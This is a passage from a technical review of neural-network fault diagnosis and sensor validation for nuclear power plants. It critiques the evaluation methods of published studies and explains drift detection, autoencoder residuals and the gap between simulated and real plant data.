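Consecutive windows in Fang and colleagues' data share 119 of their 120 seconds. If a researcher cut all the runs into windows and put a random 60% of them into the training set, the chance that at least one of the six windows nearest a test window, three on each side, was a training window would be 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%. Nearly every test window would so have a near-copy in the training set. A network could then score very well by memorising the curves of particular runs, and the test would not measure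 how well the network handles break sizes absent from its training data.

Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole runs to either training or testing before cutting any windows. Li and colleagues did so, randomly dividing 346 simulated LOCAs into 276 for training and 70 for testing. This is a sound test of break sizes between those in the training set, but a fairly easy one. With so many runs at only two positions, most test breaks will be almost the same size as a training break. Withholding a whole range of sizes, or one starting power, would make the test harder.

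Fang and colleagues divided their data in the ratio 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets before cutting it into windows. They do not state whether they kept each run whole. If they divided each run in time, all 60 simulated breaks and ruptures would appear in both the training and the test set. Either way, the full two-minute windows of normal operation for both training and testing have to come from the single normal run, because each fault run starts with only 40 seconds of normal operation.

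They also used the test set for tuning, which should be done on a separate validation set. An automatic search tried different learning rates, filter lengths and other settings, and picked those with the best accuracy on the test data. Settings chosen this way will usually be somewhat less accurate on new data than on the test set.

Stefenon and Yow used cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the test set. They split the data by individual sample, and they seem to have simulated each malfunction only once. If so, samples from the same run must have been in both the training and test sets.

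### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading when the classes differ in size. Only 6% of Fang and colleagues' samples are normal, so a network that called every normal sample a fault and made no other mistakes would still be 94% accurate. Precision and recall are more informative. For tube ruptures, precision is the share of the network's tube-rupture diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual tube ruptures that it identifies. The F1 score combines them:

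F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging the F1 scores of all conditions gives a rare condition as much weight as a common one.

The published scores come from quite different tasks:

| Study | Task | Test data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | name one of four conditions | a fifth of the data, also used for tuning | F1 0.9844 |
| Li and colleagues | tell hot-side from cold-side breaks | 70 whole runs | accuracy 0.969 |
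| Stefenon and Yow | tell two classes apart | individual samples, in cross-validation | above 0.96 on average |
| Ateya and Salman | name the accident | simulated CPR1000 accidents | accuracy 97.1% within 100 s, 99.88% at the end |
| Ohemeng and Sheldon | detect any departure from normal | 102 normal and 110,369 accident readings | AUC 0.9989 |

Fang and colleagues' score was a good result for its time, but their comparisons suggest that the convolutional design contributed little to it. The plain temporal convolutional network had an F1 of 0.9204. Self-attention raised this to 0.9724, and the residual block to 0.9844. A recurrent network, which reads the signals one moment at a time, reached 0.9801 with the same two additions. Small test sets make such gaps even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' network scored 0.969 and a simpler convolutional network 0.949, a difference of one or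 two runs out of 70.

Stefenon and Yow's result is much narrower than its headline suggests. They repeated the training 50 times, and accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all centred above 0.96. But the trials differed only in the network's random starting weights, so they show that training is stable and provide no evidence about new faults. Each test also covers only one malfunction, so the network never has to distinguish a tube rupture from a LOCA. One class is normal operation, and the other is normal operation with some readings replaced by readings from that malfunction, to imitate a faulty sensor.

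Most of the comparisons use just 10 to 30 samples with five readings each. With 10 samples, the network reached an accuracy of 0.967, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. With 30 samples, two conventional methods matched the network at 0.978. Its advantage may therefore be limited to very small datasets, which it was designed for, whereas a simulator can produce thousands of samples.

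The highest figures belong to Ateya and Salman's physics-guided network, as reported by Ohemeng and Sheldon. It is based on Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary h of the signals. *A Dual-Channel Enhanced Mamba Model for Fault Detection in Grid-Connected Photovoltaic Systems*, a study of solar power, gives the basic equations:

h_k = A · h_(k−1) + B · x_k

y_k = C · h_k

At each step k, the network updates the summary with the new reading x_k and calculates an output y_k from the updated summary. Earlier networks of this type used the same A, B and C at every step. Mamba adjusts the update to the reading, so it can keep a sudden pressure drop in the summary and let random fluctuations fade. Ateya and Salman's data came from PCTRAN but not from NPPAD, so their 99.88% cannot be ranked against NPPAD results. How well that score measures the network's ability to diagnose new accidents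 depends on how they divided the runs.

### A classical detector on NPPAD

In October 2026, Ohemeng and Sheldon tested a much older method on NPPAD. Their chi-squared detector calculates how far a set of readings x is from normal operation:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ contains the average of each reading in normal operation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the readings vary and how they vary together. For a single reading, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. With several readings, D² also depends on how they usually vary together, so if steam flow and feedwater flow normally rise together, a rise in only one gives a larger D² than a rise in both.

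The detector needs no fault examples. Ohemeng and Sheldon calculated μ and Σ for 96 variables from 200 randomly chosen readings among NPPAD's 302 normal ones. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of those 200 would exceed it. One of the other 102 readings triggered a false alarm, a rate of 0.98%. With so few readings, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 5.34%.

The AUC of 0.9989 is the probability that a randomly chosen accident reading has a higher D² than a randomly chosen normal one. The order is wrong in only about one pair in 900. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 96.61% of all accident readings, with large differences between faults:

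| Fault | Share of readings flagged |
|---|---|
| Load rejection | 70.6% |
| Rod insertion | 92.5% |
| Turbine trip | 97.1% |
| Each of the other 14 | 100% |

Ohemeng and Sheldon attribute the three weaker results to the control system, which partly compensates for the disturbance and brings the readings back towards normal. This is probably only part of the explanation, because in the load rejection they plot, D² starts near the threshold and rises slowly for more than an hour, although they say the control system compensates within seconds. NPPAD's normal record also drifts, so slow drift in the simulation, rather than the load rejection, may have caused some of the later alarms.

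The same drift casts doubt on the false-alarm rate, which rose above 30% when Ohemeng and Sheldon divided the normal readings by time instead of at random. The division by time is closer to actual use, because a detector in a plant always works on readings taken after its calibration. Ohemeng and Sheldon regard the random division as the valid one because it makes the two groups statistically alike, but it does so by mixing readings taken ten seconds apart, much as a random division of windows would.

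Ohemeng and Sheldon's sensitivity check is further evidence that accidents in NPPAD are easy to detect. Because 200 readings are too few to estimate the relationships among 96 variables reliably, they blended Σ with a simple matrix that treats all variables as unrelated and equally variable. The AUC changed by less than 0.001 as they varied the simple matrix's share of the blend from 0% to 100%. At 100%, D² is the ordinary squared distance from the average, so even this crude measure separates the accidents from normal operation almost perfectly. Detecting 99% of NPPAD's accidents with a neural network therefore doesn't show that the network's complexity is needed. Not every kind of deviation is this easy to detect, since the chi-squared detector mostly missed small artificial sensor errors.

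These detection scores are not directly comparable with diagnosis scores. A detector that responds the same way to a tube rupture and a LOCA can have a perfect AUC, but its output cannot show an operator which one has occurred. A classifier can be accurate on faults and still raise many false alarms if its test set contains few normal readings. The scales also differ, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an accuracy of about 6% on 18 equally common conditions.

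NPPAD could still be a hard test of diagnosis, because Ohemeng and Sheldon's result doesn't show how similar its faults are to one another. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to a simple classifier, such as one that picks the fault whose average readings are closest to those being diagnosed. If it did nearly as well as the neural network, NPPAD would be a poor way to compare network designs.

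### Time to a correct diagnosis

A score computed over whole runs can hide slow diagnosis. Fang and colleagues' fault runs each contain 860 seconds of readings after the fault begins. A network that named the fault incorrectly for the first minute, when operators know least, and correctly afterward would be right for 93% of those 860 seconds.

The physics-guided network's two figures are more useful. About 29 in 1,000 diagnoses are wrong at 100 seconds, and about 1 in 1,000 at the end. In the NRC's typical tube rupture, the reactor trips after 232 seconds, so most correct diagnoses would come well before the trip. A fuller report would give each fault's accuracy at several times after the fault begins.

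Delay also depends on the alarm threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Ohemeng and Sheldon set this rate at 2.94% for all methods. The chi-squared detector flagged 98.7% of accident readings, and a detector that checks each variable separately flagged 91.2%.

Their median detection delay, however, is zero seconds, which is little evidence of how quickly they would detect a fault in a real plant. The calculation assumes that NPPAD's accident files begin when the fault does. If the files instead begin with 20 seconds of normal operation, an alarm at zero seconds is a false alarm.

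### Scores for each fault

An average score can also hide poor performance on one fault. In Stefenon and Yow's tests, accuracy was 0.95 to 0.98 for a loss of AC power, tube ruptures and a steam line break. For a break in the letdown line, accuracy was 0.90 and F1 was only 0.76. That F1 is uncertain because it varied by about 0.40 between test rounds. Stefenon and Yow also set the malfunctions to 1,000% of normal, and a smaller letdown break would presumably be harder to recognise.

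A confusion matrix shows which wrong diagnoses the network gave for each condition. It has a row for each actual condition and a column for each diagnosis, so a tube rupture that the network diagnoses as a LOCA adds one to the cell in the tube-rupture row and the LOCA column. Some confusions matter more than others. Naming the wrong steam generator in a tube rupture could lead operators to isolate a healthy one, while confusing a turbine trip with a full load rejection may have little effect on what they do next.

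### Finding out what the network relies on

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a network's answer. Li and colleagues used LIME for the position of the break and Grad-CAM++ for its size. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one example, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. Grad-CAM++ calculates how strongly the answer depends on the patterns found by the last convolutional layer.

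The level in the safety injection tanks ranked first, followed by the speed of the coolant pump in the broken loop and the reactor pressure. The tank level mattered greatly in some runs but hardly at all in most. Li and colleagues explain that the tanks inject water during the 100-second recording only if the break is large enough. The network was apparently using the start of injection as a sign of a large break. This is physically sound, but it makes the diagnosis depend on the simulated injection pressure and break flow. If either is wrong, injection starts at the wrong time and the estimated break size will also be wrong.

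The second-ranked signal may reflect an artefact of the dataset. Li and colleagues identify the broken loop as the first one, so they seem to have simulated every break there. A network trained on such data can learn to use readings from the first loop's pump but not from the other two, and it may then misdiagnose a break in another loop. Fang and colleagues also placed all their faults in the first loop. Simulating breaks in every loop would solve this. If the loops are otherwise identical, swapping their signals in copies of existing runs would also work.

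Attribution can expose other shortcuts. If the important readings come from before the fault starts, the network may have learned when faults are usually inserted. If the flow through a broken tube ranks first, the network is using a quantity that no plant measures. The researcher can check for a shortcut by removing the suspect signal, retraining and seeing whether the score drops sharply.

Li and colleagues retrained their network on the 15 highest-ranked signals. Training took a quarter of the time, and accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. The other 23 signals were therefore largely redundant in the simulator, where every reading is exact. In a plant, they could still help check for a faulty instrument.

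Several newer methods are designed for signals that change over time. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* cites one of them, WindowSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a result among its contributors. Damaged bearings in rotating machines vibrate in known frequency bands, and *Physics‑Guided Tiny‑Mamba Transformer for Reliability‑Aware Early Fault Warning* (2026) scores how well its network's attention matches those bands. A similar check for a tube rupture could compare the most important signals with those in the NRC's description of the accident. Agreement would show that the network relies on sensible signals, but the simulated readings of those signals could still be wrong.

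### Test data that developers never see

Even careful researchers can overfit a public test set by trying one design after another and publishing the best. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark whose test data stay hidden. Developers train their models on the public data, and an independent referee scores the predictions and publishes the results on a leaderboard. The data cover five systems, including a molten salt reactor, a small research reactor and an experimental cooling loop. The twelve scores measure how well a model forecasts or reconstructs a system's state, including from noisy or scarce data, but not how well it diagnoses faults.

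In the first results, for the molten salt reactor, only one of the 18 methods did better than repeating the last observed state. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, repeating the last state averaged 62.7 and the best method scored 71.0. LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, scored 50.1, which might have looked respectable without that baseline. Price and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the small amount of training data and to the slow changes in the simulated reactor.

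A similar benchmark for fault diagnosis could withhold whole runs, with new severities, starting powers and insertion times, and publish the results of a simple classifier beside those of the networks. This would prevent most of the leakage and tuning problems described above. It would not detect errors in the simulator, however carefully researchers kept the test runs separate, because those runs would contain the same errors. In NPPAD's load rejections, for example, the steam generator level initially moves in the wrong direction. A network that learned this pattern would diagnose the test runs correctly, while one trained on the correct direction might be marked wrong.

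## Making sure the plant's measurements can be trusted

A diagnostic network in a working plant depends on instruments that can give wrong readings even when the plant is healthy. One wrong reading can raise a false alarm, hide a real fault or change the diagnosis. Engineers therefore try to find faulty readings before the network uses them, a task called signal validation.

### How readings go wrong

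For a single instrument, the reading y at time t is

y(t) = x(t) + e(t) + w(t)

where x is the true value, e the instrument's error and w random noise. Ohemeng and Sheldon use a version of this equation in which e is an attacker's manipulation, but it covers ordinary faults too:

| Fault | Reading, ignoring noise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | the error is constant |
| Miscalibration | y = a·x + b | the error depends on the true value |
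| Drift | y = x + k(t − t₀) | the error grows at rate k from time t₀ |
| Stuck value | y = c | the reading no longer changes |
| Lost sample | no value | the record has a gap |
| Timing error | y(t) = x(t − τ) | the value is τ seconds old |
| Tampering | y = x + e, or y(t) = x(t − T) | an attacker adds an error or replays an old recording |

The pressure gauge at Ginna that read about 50 psi too low had a bias, but studies don't all define bias the same way. *Fault Detection in Axial Deformation Sensors for Hydraulic Turbine Head-Cover Fastening Bolts*, a 2026 study of hydroelectric turbines, simulates it as a percentage of the reading. The difference matters in an accident because if reactor pressure falls from 155 to 50 bar, a 2% error shrinks from 3.1 to 1 bar, while a constant error stays at 3.1 bar.

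Technicians usually recalibrate sensors during refuelling outages, about every 18 months. According to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, this work is expensive, exposes staff to radiation and can introduce errors into sensors that had none. In advanced reactors the interval may grow to between four and six years, which gives drift more time to build up.

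Some delays between signals are normal. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a pump's current changes almost instantly when the pump stops, while temperatures change slowly, and that a thermometer far from the core may respond minutes or even hours after one near it. A network can learn these delays because they recur, but it cannot learn to expect a clock error that begins after training.

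A replay attack is particularly hard to detect from the readings alone. If the attacker replays every signal from the same period of normal operation, the readings agree with one another. An instrument outside the digital network would still give the true value, which is why Ohemeng and Sheldon suggest a separate analogue shutdown circuit.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator light in the control room helped hide a pressuriser relief valve that had stuck open. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed the valve's failure eight days after the accident began. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators therefore thought the valve was closed.

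*A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (Choi and Lee, 2020) describes this as a sensor fault. Strictly speaking, the light had none of the errors in the table, because it correctly showed the command sent to the valve. The operators needed the valve's position, which recalibrating the light would not have given them.

The same mistake can enter a neural network's inputs. A simulator calculates whether the valve is open, so its recordings can contain the true position. If the plant computer stores only the command, the network will receive "closed" when the valve has been told to close but stays open, although its training examples had "open" for that fault. Researchers should find out what each plant signal physically measures before matching it to a simulator variable of the same name.

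### Comparing redundant channels

Plants measure most of their important quantities with several instruments, and the simplest check is to compare the readings. Suppose the four pressure channels on a pressuriser read 154.2, 154.0, 154.1 and 151.9 bar. The median is 154.05 bar. Three channels are within 0.15 bar of it and the fourth is 2.15 bar below, so the fourth is probably faulty. The average would be a worse reference, because the faulty channel lowers it to 153.55 bar and makes the other three look about half a bar too high.

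With only two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is faulty. Even four channels can agree on a wrong value if a technician calibrated them all against the same inaccurate test gauge. In *MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give such shared failures and the cost of extra sensors as the main limits of comparing channels. They also list other routine checks for whether a reading is within a reasonable range, jumps suddenly or stays suspiciously constant.

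Channels can be checked against each other only if they measure the same thing. Three level gauges on one steam generator should agree, but they may correctly differ from those on another generator. If all three rise together, the cause is probably a real change in the plant, such as a tube rupture.

### Checking mass and energy balances

Conservation laws connect instruments that measure different quantities. For one steam generator, the mass balance is

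dM/dt = W_fw − W_s

where M is the mass of water and steam inside, W_fw the feedwater flow and W_s the steam flow. (The small flow that operators bleed off is left out here.) In an AP1000 at full power, each steam generator produces about 943 kg/s of steam. If its feedwater meter reads 2% low, the measured inflow is 19 kg/s less than the outflow. At that rate the steam generator would lose 11 tonnes in ten minutes. If its level stays constant instead, one of the readings must be wrong or water must be entering from somewhere else.

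A ruptured tube would also let water in. The 19 kg/s imbalance is about 40% of the leak at Ginna, so this check alone cannot distinguish a modest meter error from a serious accident. Readings from the reactor circuit and the condenser's radiation monitor can be used to tell them apart because, of the two, only a tube rupture changes those readings.

Engineers can also use an energy balance, comparing the heat calculated from the feedwater flow with the heat calculated from the coolant flow and temperatures. The faulty feedwater flow would make the first figure about 34 MW too low for that steam generator. The neutron detectors are less useful for this comparison because plants normally calibrate them against the steam-side heat balance. An error in the feedwater flow can therefore carry over into the neutron reading, so that the two agree even though both are wrong.

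Both balances are easiest to use in steady operation. During a transient, engineers have to estimate how much water and heat the equipment is storing, and that estimate relies on more instruments.

### Reconstructing each reading from the others

An autoencoder can learn relationships among readings that have no simple equation. It is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the full set from them. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it rebuilds consistent readings accurately and inconsistent ones badly. The difference between a reading and its reconstruction is the residual:

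r = y − ŷ

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. Yi and colleagues set their threshold on normal data kept out of training, because reconstruction errors are usually larger on new data.

Here is an example with invented figures. In normal operation, the residual for steam pressure averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.10 bar. The sensor then drifts upward by 0.02 bar a day. The three-standard-deviation rule raises an alarm on day 16, when the sensor reads 57.92 bar and the reconstruction is 57.60 bar.

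Adding up small deviations detects the drift sooner. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test calculates

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + r/σ − 0.5)

where σ is the residual's standard deviation, and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. The 0.5 keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Without noise, the test would run as follows:

| Day | Residual (bar) | r/σ | S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.1 | none |
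| 6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.6 | none |
| 9 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 4.9 | none |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 6.4 | CUSUM |
| 16 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 19.6 | both |

*Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, a 2026 study of air-quality and light sensors, reports that such tests respond well to the persistent shift that slow drift produces. They also suit slow drift because engineers can apply them to daily averages, whereas checking every reading separately produces many false alarms. If 60 residuals are normally distributed and the plant computer checks each one every second, they would break the three-standard-deviation rule about 14,000 times a day by chance.

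Nuclear plants have used this approach for decades. In 1995 the NRC published a report concluding that plants can monitor the calibration drift of sensors during operation. *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Signal Validation* describes early autoencoders at the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida and a research reactor at Oak Ridge, where drifts of about 0.5% of an instrument's full range were detectable. Research that began in 1994 at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway led to a system called PEANO. According to *Large-scale signal reconstruction for sensor monitoring and diagnostics in nuclear power plants*, PEANO succeeded in various practical applications, although a single model could handle only a limited number of signals.

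These results mostly concern steady operation. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that the evidence is weaker for plants that follow changes in electricity demand than for those at constant full load. Accidents are harder still, because they change the relationships the autoencoder has learned. Many residuals then grow at once, and healthy sensors look faulty.

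In a small tube leak, the radiation monitor may be the only instrument that shows a clear change. An autoencoder trained on normal operation would reconstruct a normal radiation level and flag the monitor. If the software then replaced the reading with its reconstruction, it would delete the best evidence of the leak. A safer design would keep the original reading, mark it as doubtful and run the diagnosis both with and without it.

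### How one bad sensor affects healthy ones

An autoencoder reconstructs each sensor's reading from all the readings, so one faulty sensor can distort the reconstructed values for healthy ones. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) calls this the "smearing-out" effect.

Take three sensors, A, B and C, whose readings always rise and fall together. A very simple autoencoder could compress them into their average and use that average as the reconstruction of each. Suppose A develops an error of 12 units while B and C correctly stay at zero:

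| Sensor | Reading | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −4 |

With an alarm threshold of 3 units, all three sensors appear faulty. A still has the largest residual here, so picking the sensor with the largest residual correctly identifies A as the faulty one. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule. The rule can fail if the autoencoder relies heavily on A, because the reconstructions then follow A's error, and B and C may have the largest residuals.

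Leaving out one sensor at a time is more reliable. B and C agree when A is left out, but a disagreement of 12 units remains when either B or C is left out, so A must be faulty. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of sensors and simultaneous faults.

The 2019 study instead added a training penalty that discourages this spreading, and searched for the faulty sensors with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to their number. It identified the right sensor in 83% of single-fault tests. This improvement is useful to maintenance staff, who can check a sensor before adjusting it, but a system that replaced readings automatically would replace the wrong one in about one case in six. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* locates the anomaly using the network's attention weights rather than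 residuals, partly because the residuals of a real anomaly may be no larger than those of normal operation.

### A diagnosis system that tolerates a faulty sensor

Choi and Lee measured how much a faulty sensor harms accident diagnosis. The network design in their 2020 study is now mainly of historical interest, but the study remains one of the clearest experiments on this question. They simulated 1,850 runs of nine kinds of accident and reactor trip on a simplified PWR simulator, recorded each run for 900 seconds, and chose 41 of the simulator's 2,217 parameters. They trained a recurrent network on 1,397 runs and tested it on the other 453. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the network gave the right condition the highest probability throughout the time from 200 to 900 seconds.

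With exact readings, the network diagnosed all 453 runs correctly. Choi and Lee then put errors into one of seven readings at a time. In four versions the reading drifted upward or downward, at two or ten times the normal rate of change, and in the fifth it stuck at zero. Average accuracy fell to 82.71%, but the effect depended strongly on the sensor:

| Faulty reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steam-side radiation | 60.04% |
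| Containment pressure | 68.65% |
| Cold-leg temperature | 83.05% |
| Steam generator level | 87.55% |
| Pressuriser pressure | 92.98% |
| Coolant flow | 93.20% |
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.47% |

The network used radiation to distinguish tube ruptures from other accidents. Only 36 of the 453 test runs were tube ruptures, so most of the mistakes must have occurred in other accidents. Presumably, a false rise in radiation made those accidents look like tube ruptures. Containment pressure distinguishes steam line breaks inside the containment from those outside it.

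To correct the errors, Choi and Lee first looked for faulty sensors with a detector from their earlier study, *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*. The detector gives a healthy sensor a score of about 1, and they treated a reading as missing when its sensor scored below 0.7. They then compared two ways of handling the missing readings. A modified network called GRU-D, which starts from the last good value and moves gradually towards the average, raised accuracy to 96.75%. Missforest, which estimates the missing reading from the others with a large set of decision trees, restored accuracy to 100% but took about nine seconds to run.

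The perfect score probably overstates what the whole system can do. Choi and Lee ran 15,855 tests on the uncorrected network, one for each combination of run, sensor and error, but 3,171 on the corrected versions, one for each run and sensor. This suggests they simply removed the faulty reading in every case, which assumes the detector had already found the right sensor. In their earlier work, detection took 140 seconds on average.

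The score also shows that the other 40 readings contained enough information to diagnose every test run. The other readings may not be enough for small leaks in a real plant, because no statistical method can reliably reconstruct a reading if no other reading responds to the same fault.

The injected errors were only partly realistic. A sensor that loses its signal can plausibly read zero, but some radiation monitors also read zero normally, so the failure might go unnoticed before an accident. The simulated drifts began one second into each recording and developed within minutes. Calibration drift usually takes months, so these errors are more like a transmitter failing during the accident. Choi and Lee deliberately made the test hard by starting the drifts early, when they affected the diagnosis most. They also assumed a single faulty sensor and no operator actions.

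### Drift tests from 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested drift detection on PCTRAN simulations of steady operation in the ACP100, a small Chinese PWR. Their autoencoder reconstructs how pairs of sensors vary together, instead of the readings themselves. For each pair, its inputs are the sums of the products of the two sensors' readings over the last 10, 30 and 60 samples. When one sensor drifts, the sums change for every pair that includes it.

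The method reached an F1 score of 0.9821, compared with 0.8617 for an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, and identified the drifting sensor with 97.12% accuracy. The drift was no more than 1% of the reading, or about 1.5 bar for pressuriser pressure. Normal pressure readings varied by about 4 bar, so a simple range check could easily have missed the drift. This is good evidence that relationships between sensors reveal errors that individual readings do not.

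The results from Zhang and colleagues are weaker evidence about drift in a plant. They tested only eight sensors, once each. Their drift rates of 1% to 5% of the nominal value per time unit were also far too fast for ordinary ageing. In their worked example, the alarm came 32 samples after the drift began. They give this delay as about 0.35 seconds at 20 samples a second, but 32 samples at that rate take 1.6 seconds, and their total of 30,000 samples in 3,000 seconds implies 3.2 seconds. By any of these figures, the drift was faster than the changes in many real accidents. A drift that took a year would barely change the readings within a 60-sample window.

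Ohemeng and Sheldon's chi-squared detector performed much worse on small drifts than on accidents. They added errors to the ten NPPAD variables with the highest variance and limited each error to a set number of that variable's standard deviations:

| Largest error (standard deviations) | Flagged by chi-squared | Flagged by PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 96.0% |

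Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler reconstruction method that works like a linear autoencoder. When the drift was 0.5 standard deviations, the chi-squared detector flagged 1.5% of the readings, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.98% without drift. With 102 readings, the difference is about half a reading, so the detector effectively missed the drift. A detector that works well for accidents may therefore work poorly for checking sensors.

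PCA's advantage is partly a result of the test. Ohemeng and Sheldon attribute it to their choice of the highest-variance variables, which PCA models explicitly, so a different choice of sensors could change the ranking. PCA also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 4.90%.

Their errors represent an attacker's tampering and are less realistic as ordinary drift. Each of the ten errors rose and fell independently, whereas an ageing instrument usually drifts in one direction, often while its neighbours remain accurate. The standard deviations also come from a simulated record without measurement noise, so an error of half a standard deviation may be smaller than a plant instrument's normal tolerance. Missing such a small error may not matter if the diagnosis stays the same. Researchers could test this by adding the same errors to a classifier's inputs and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

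The title of Stefenon and Yow's study describes their network as robust to sensor drift, but they acknowledge that they did not simulate gradual drift or calibration bias. They imitated a faulty sensor by placing accident readings in normal data. This produces a sudden, large inconsistency, like that from a broken sensor or a swapped cable, so the test provides little evidence of how the network would handle an error that grows over months.

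### Records that make plant data usable

Stored plant data can help train or test a network only if researchers also have four kinds of records of how the instruments and the plant were set up when the data were recorded.

**Calibration history.** Technicians record an instrument's error before they adjust it ("as found") and afterwards ("as left"). Suppose they left a pressure transmitter reading correctly and found it reading 0.9 bar high 18 months later. If it drifted steadily, its readings during a trip in the tenth month were about 0.5 bar too high. Researchers can correct for this, or at least allow for an error between 0 and 0.9 bar. The record should also include sensor replacements and range changes, which can cause sudden steps in the data.

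Researchers need to know which clock stamped each signal, how far the clocks differed, and whether the stamp gives the time of measurement or of storage. In a tube rupture, a ten-second clock error could reverse the recorded order of emergency injection and feedwater shut-off. Many plant archives save a new value only when a reading changes by a set amount, so a flat line may come from the archive's settings rather than a stuck sensor. Filled-in gaps need a flag because a network could otherwise learn the filling method as if it were plant behaviour.

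Yi and colleagues used real data from 30 types of sensors around a main pump that had tripped. They aligned the time stamps at one-second intervals, then delayed ten of the signals by about 200 seconds to make the task harder. These delays were artificial, since the natural ones were only seconds long. They applied the same delay to the training and test data, so the networks could learn it. The experiment is a fair test of constant delays, but it does not test what happens when a clock slips after training.

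**Plant configuration.** The record should state the reactor's power, the equipment in service, valve positions, setpoints and the stage of the fuel cycle, since all of these affect the readings. Someone studying the Three Mile Island recording without knowing that the auxiliary feedwater valves were closed could wrongly attribute the missing flow to the accident or to a faulty flow meter.

In a plant, unlike in a simulator, someone has to establish what happened before the data can be labelled. Yi and colleagues labelled the abnormal periods by hand, which was fairly easy for a pump trip in otherwise steady data. For subtler faults, labels based only on the plant's readings can be circular, because the network is then scored on whether it agrees with a person who looked at the same readings.

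*Peak-Load-Regulation Nuclear Power Unit Fault Diagnosis Using Thermal Sensors* describes a turbine-side case at a 1,211 MW nuclear unit. While the unit was adjusting its output to demand, the reheat steam pressure reading was abnormal, and the researchers selected that sensor for diagnosis. But main steam flow, turbine exhaust pressure and condenser temperature had also passed their thresholds, though less noticeably. A bad pressure sensor, a change in the steam circuit or both could explain these readings. Recalibrating the sensor and inspecting the equipment could show which explanation is correct.

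A useful label records what the maintenance staff found, which component was affected, how severe the damage was and when the first symptoms appeared, which may be long before the work order. Cases without a finding should stay marked as unconfirmed. Periods labelled "normal" also need checking. In the 2008 test at Robinson, the recording showed a valve closing unexpectedly and nobody followed it up, so a researcher relying on the maintenance records would probably have used the recording as an example of healthy operation.

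## Moving from the simulator to the real plant

A network that diagnoses simulated faults well may do much worse in a real plant because simulator data differ from what the plant would produce in the same situation. This difference is called the simulation gap. Test runs from the same simulator share its errors, so engineers need plant recordings to measure the gap. Most plant recordings show normal operation, which limits both how well engineers can measure the gap and which methods they can use to close it.

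### Why simulated and real readings differ

Wrong setpoints and simplified physics cause part of the gap. Another part would remain even if the simulator matched the design documents exactly, because the readings also depend on the plant's condition, the season and the crew:

| Cause | Effect on the readings | Where to find the real value |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | readings fluctuate in steady operation | recordings of normal operation |
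| Control tuning | levels and pressures return to normal faster or slower | controller settings, recorded load changes |
| Ageing | valves close later, heat exchangers transfer less heat | maintenance records, a recent heat balance |
| Fuel burn-up | core power responds more or less strongly to temperature | core calculations for the current fuel cycle |
| Cooling-water temperature | condenser pressure and electrical output change with the season | thermometer at the water intake |
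| Operator actions | flows and levels change course when the crew intervenes | control-room log |

The amount of noise varies between instruments. Yi and colleagues report that vibration and flow signals in real plant data fluctuate strongly, while temperatures have almost no noise. Adding the same percentage of noise to every simulated reading would therefore make the temperatures too noisy or the flows too clean.

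Cooling water temperature strongly affects the turbine side of the plant because it changes the pressure in the condenser. Steam that condenses at 30 °C has a pressure of about 42 millibars, and at 40 °C about 74. If a simulator always uses winter water temperatures, a network trained on its data could mistake normal summer operation for a loss of condenser vacuum.

Fuel burn-up changes the core throughout each cycle. To account for this, Papaoikonomou, Wingate and colleagues simulated separate datasets for a Swiss PWR in *Deep learning techniques for in-core perturbation identification and localization* (2022), one for the middle of a fuel cycle and one for the beginning of the next.

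The size of the gap between simulator and plant depends on the fault as well as the reading. Cooling-water temperature matters a great deal for a loss of vacuum but very little for the first minutes of a tube rupture, so a single correction for all faults is unlikely to work.

### How a small gap causes misdiagnosis

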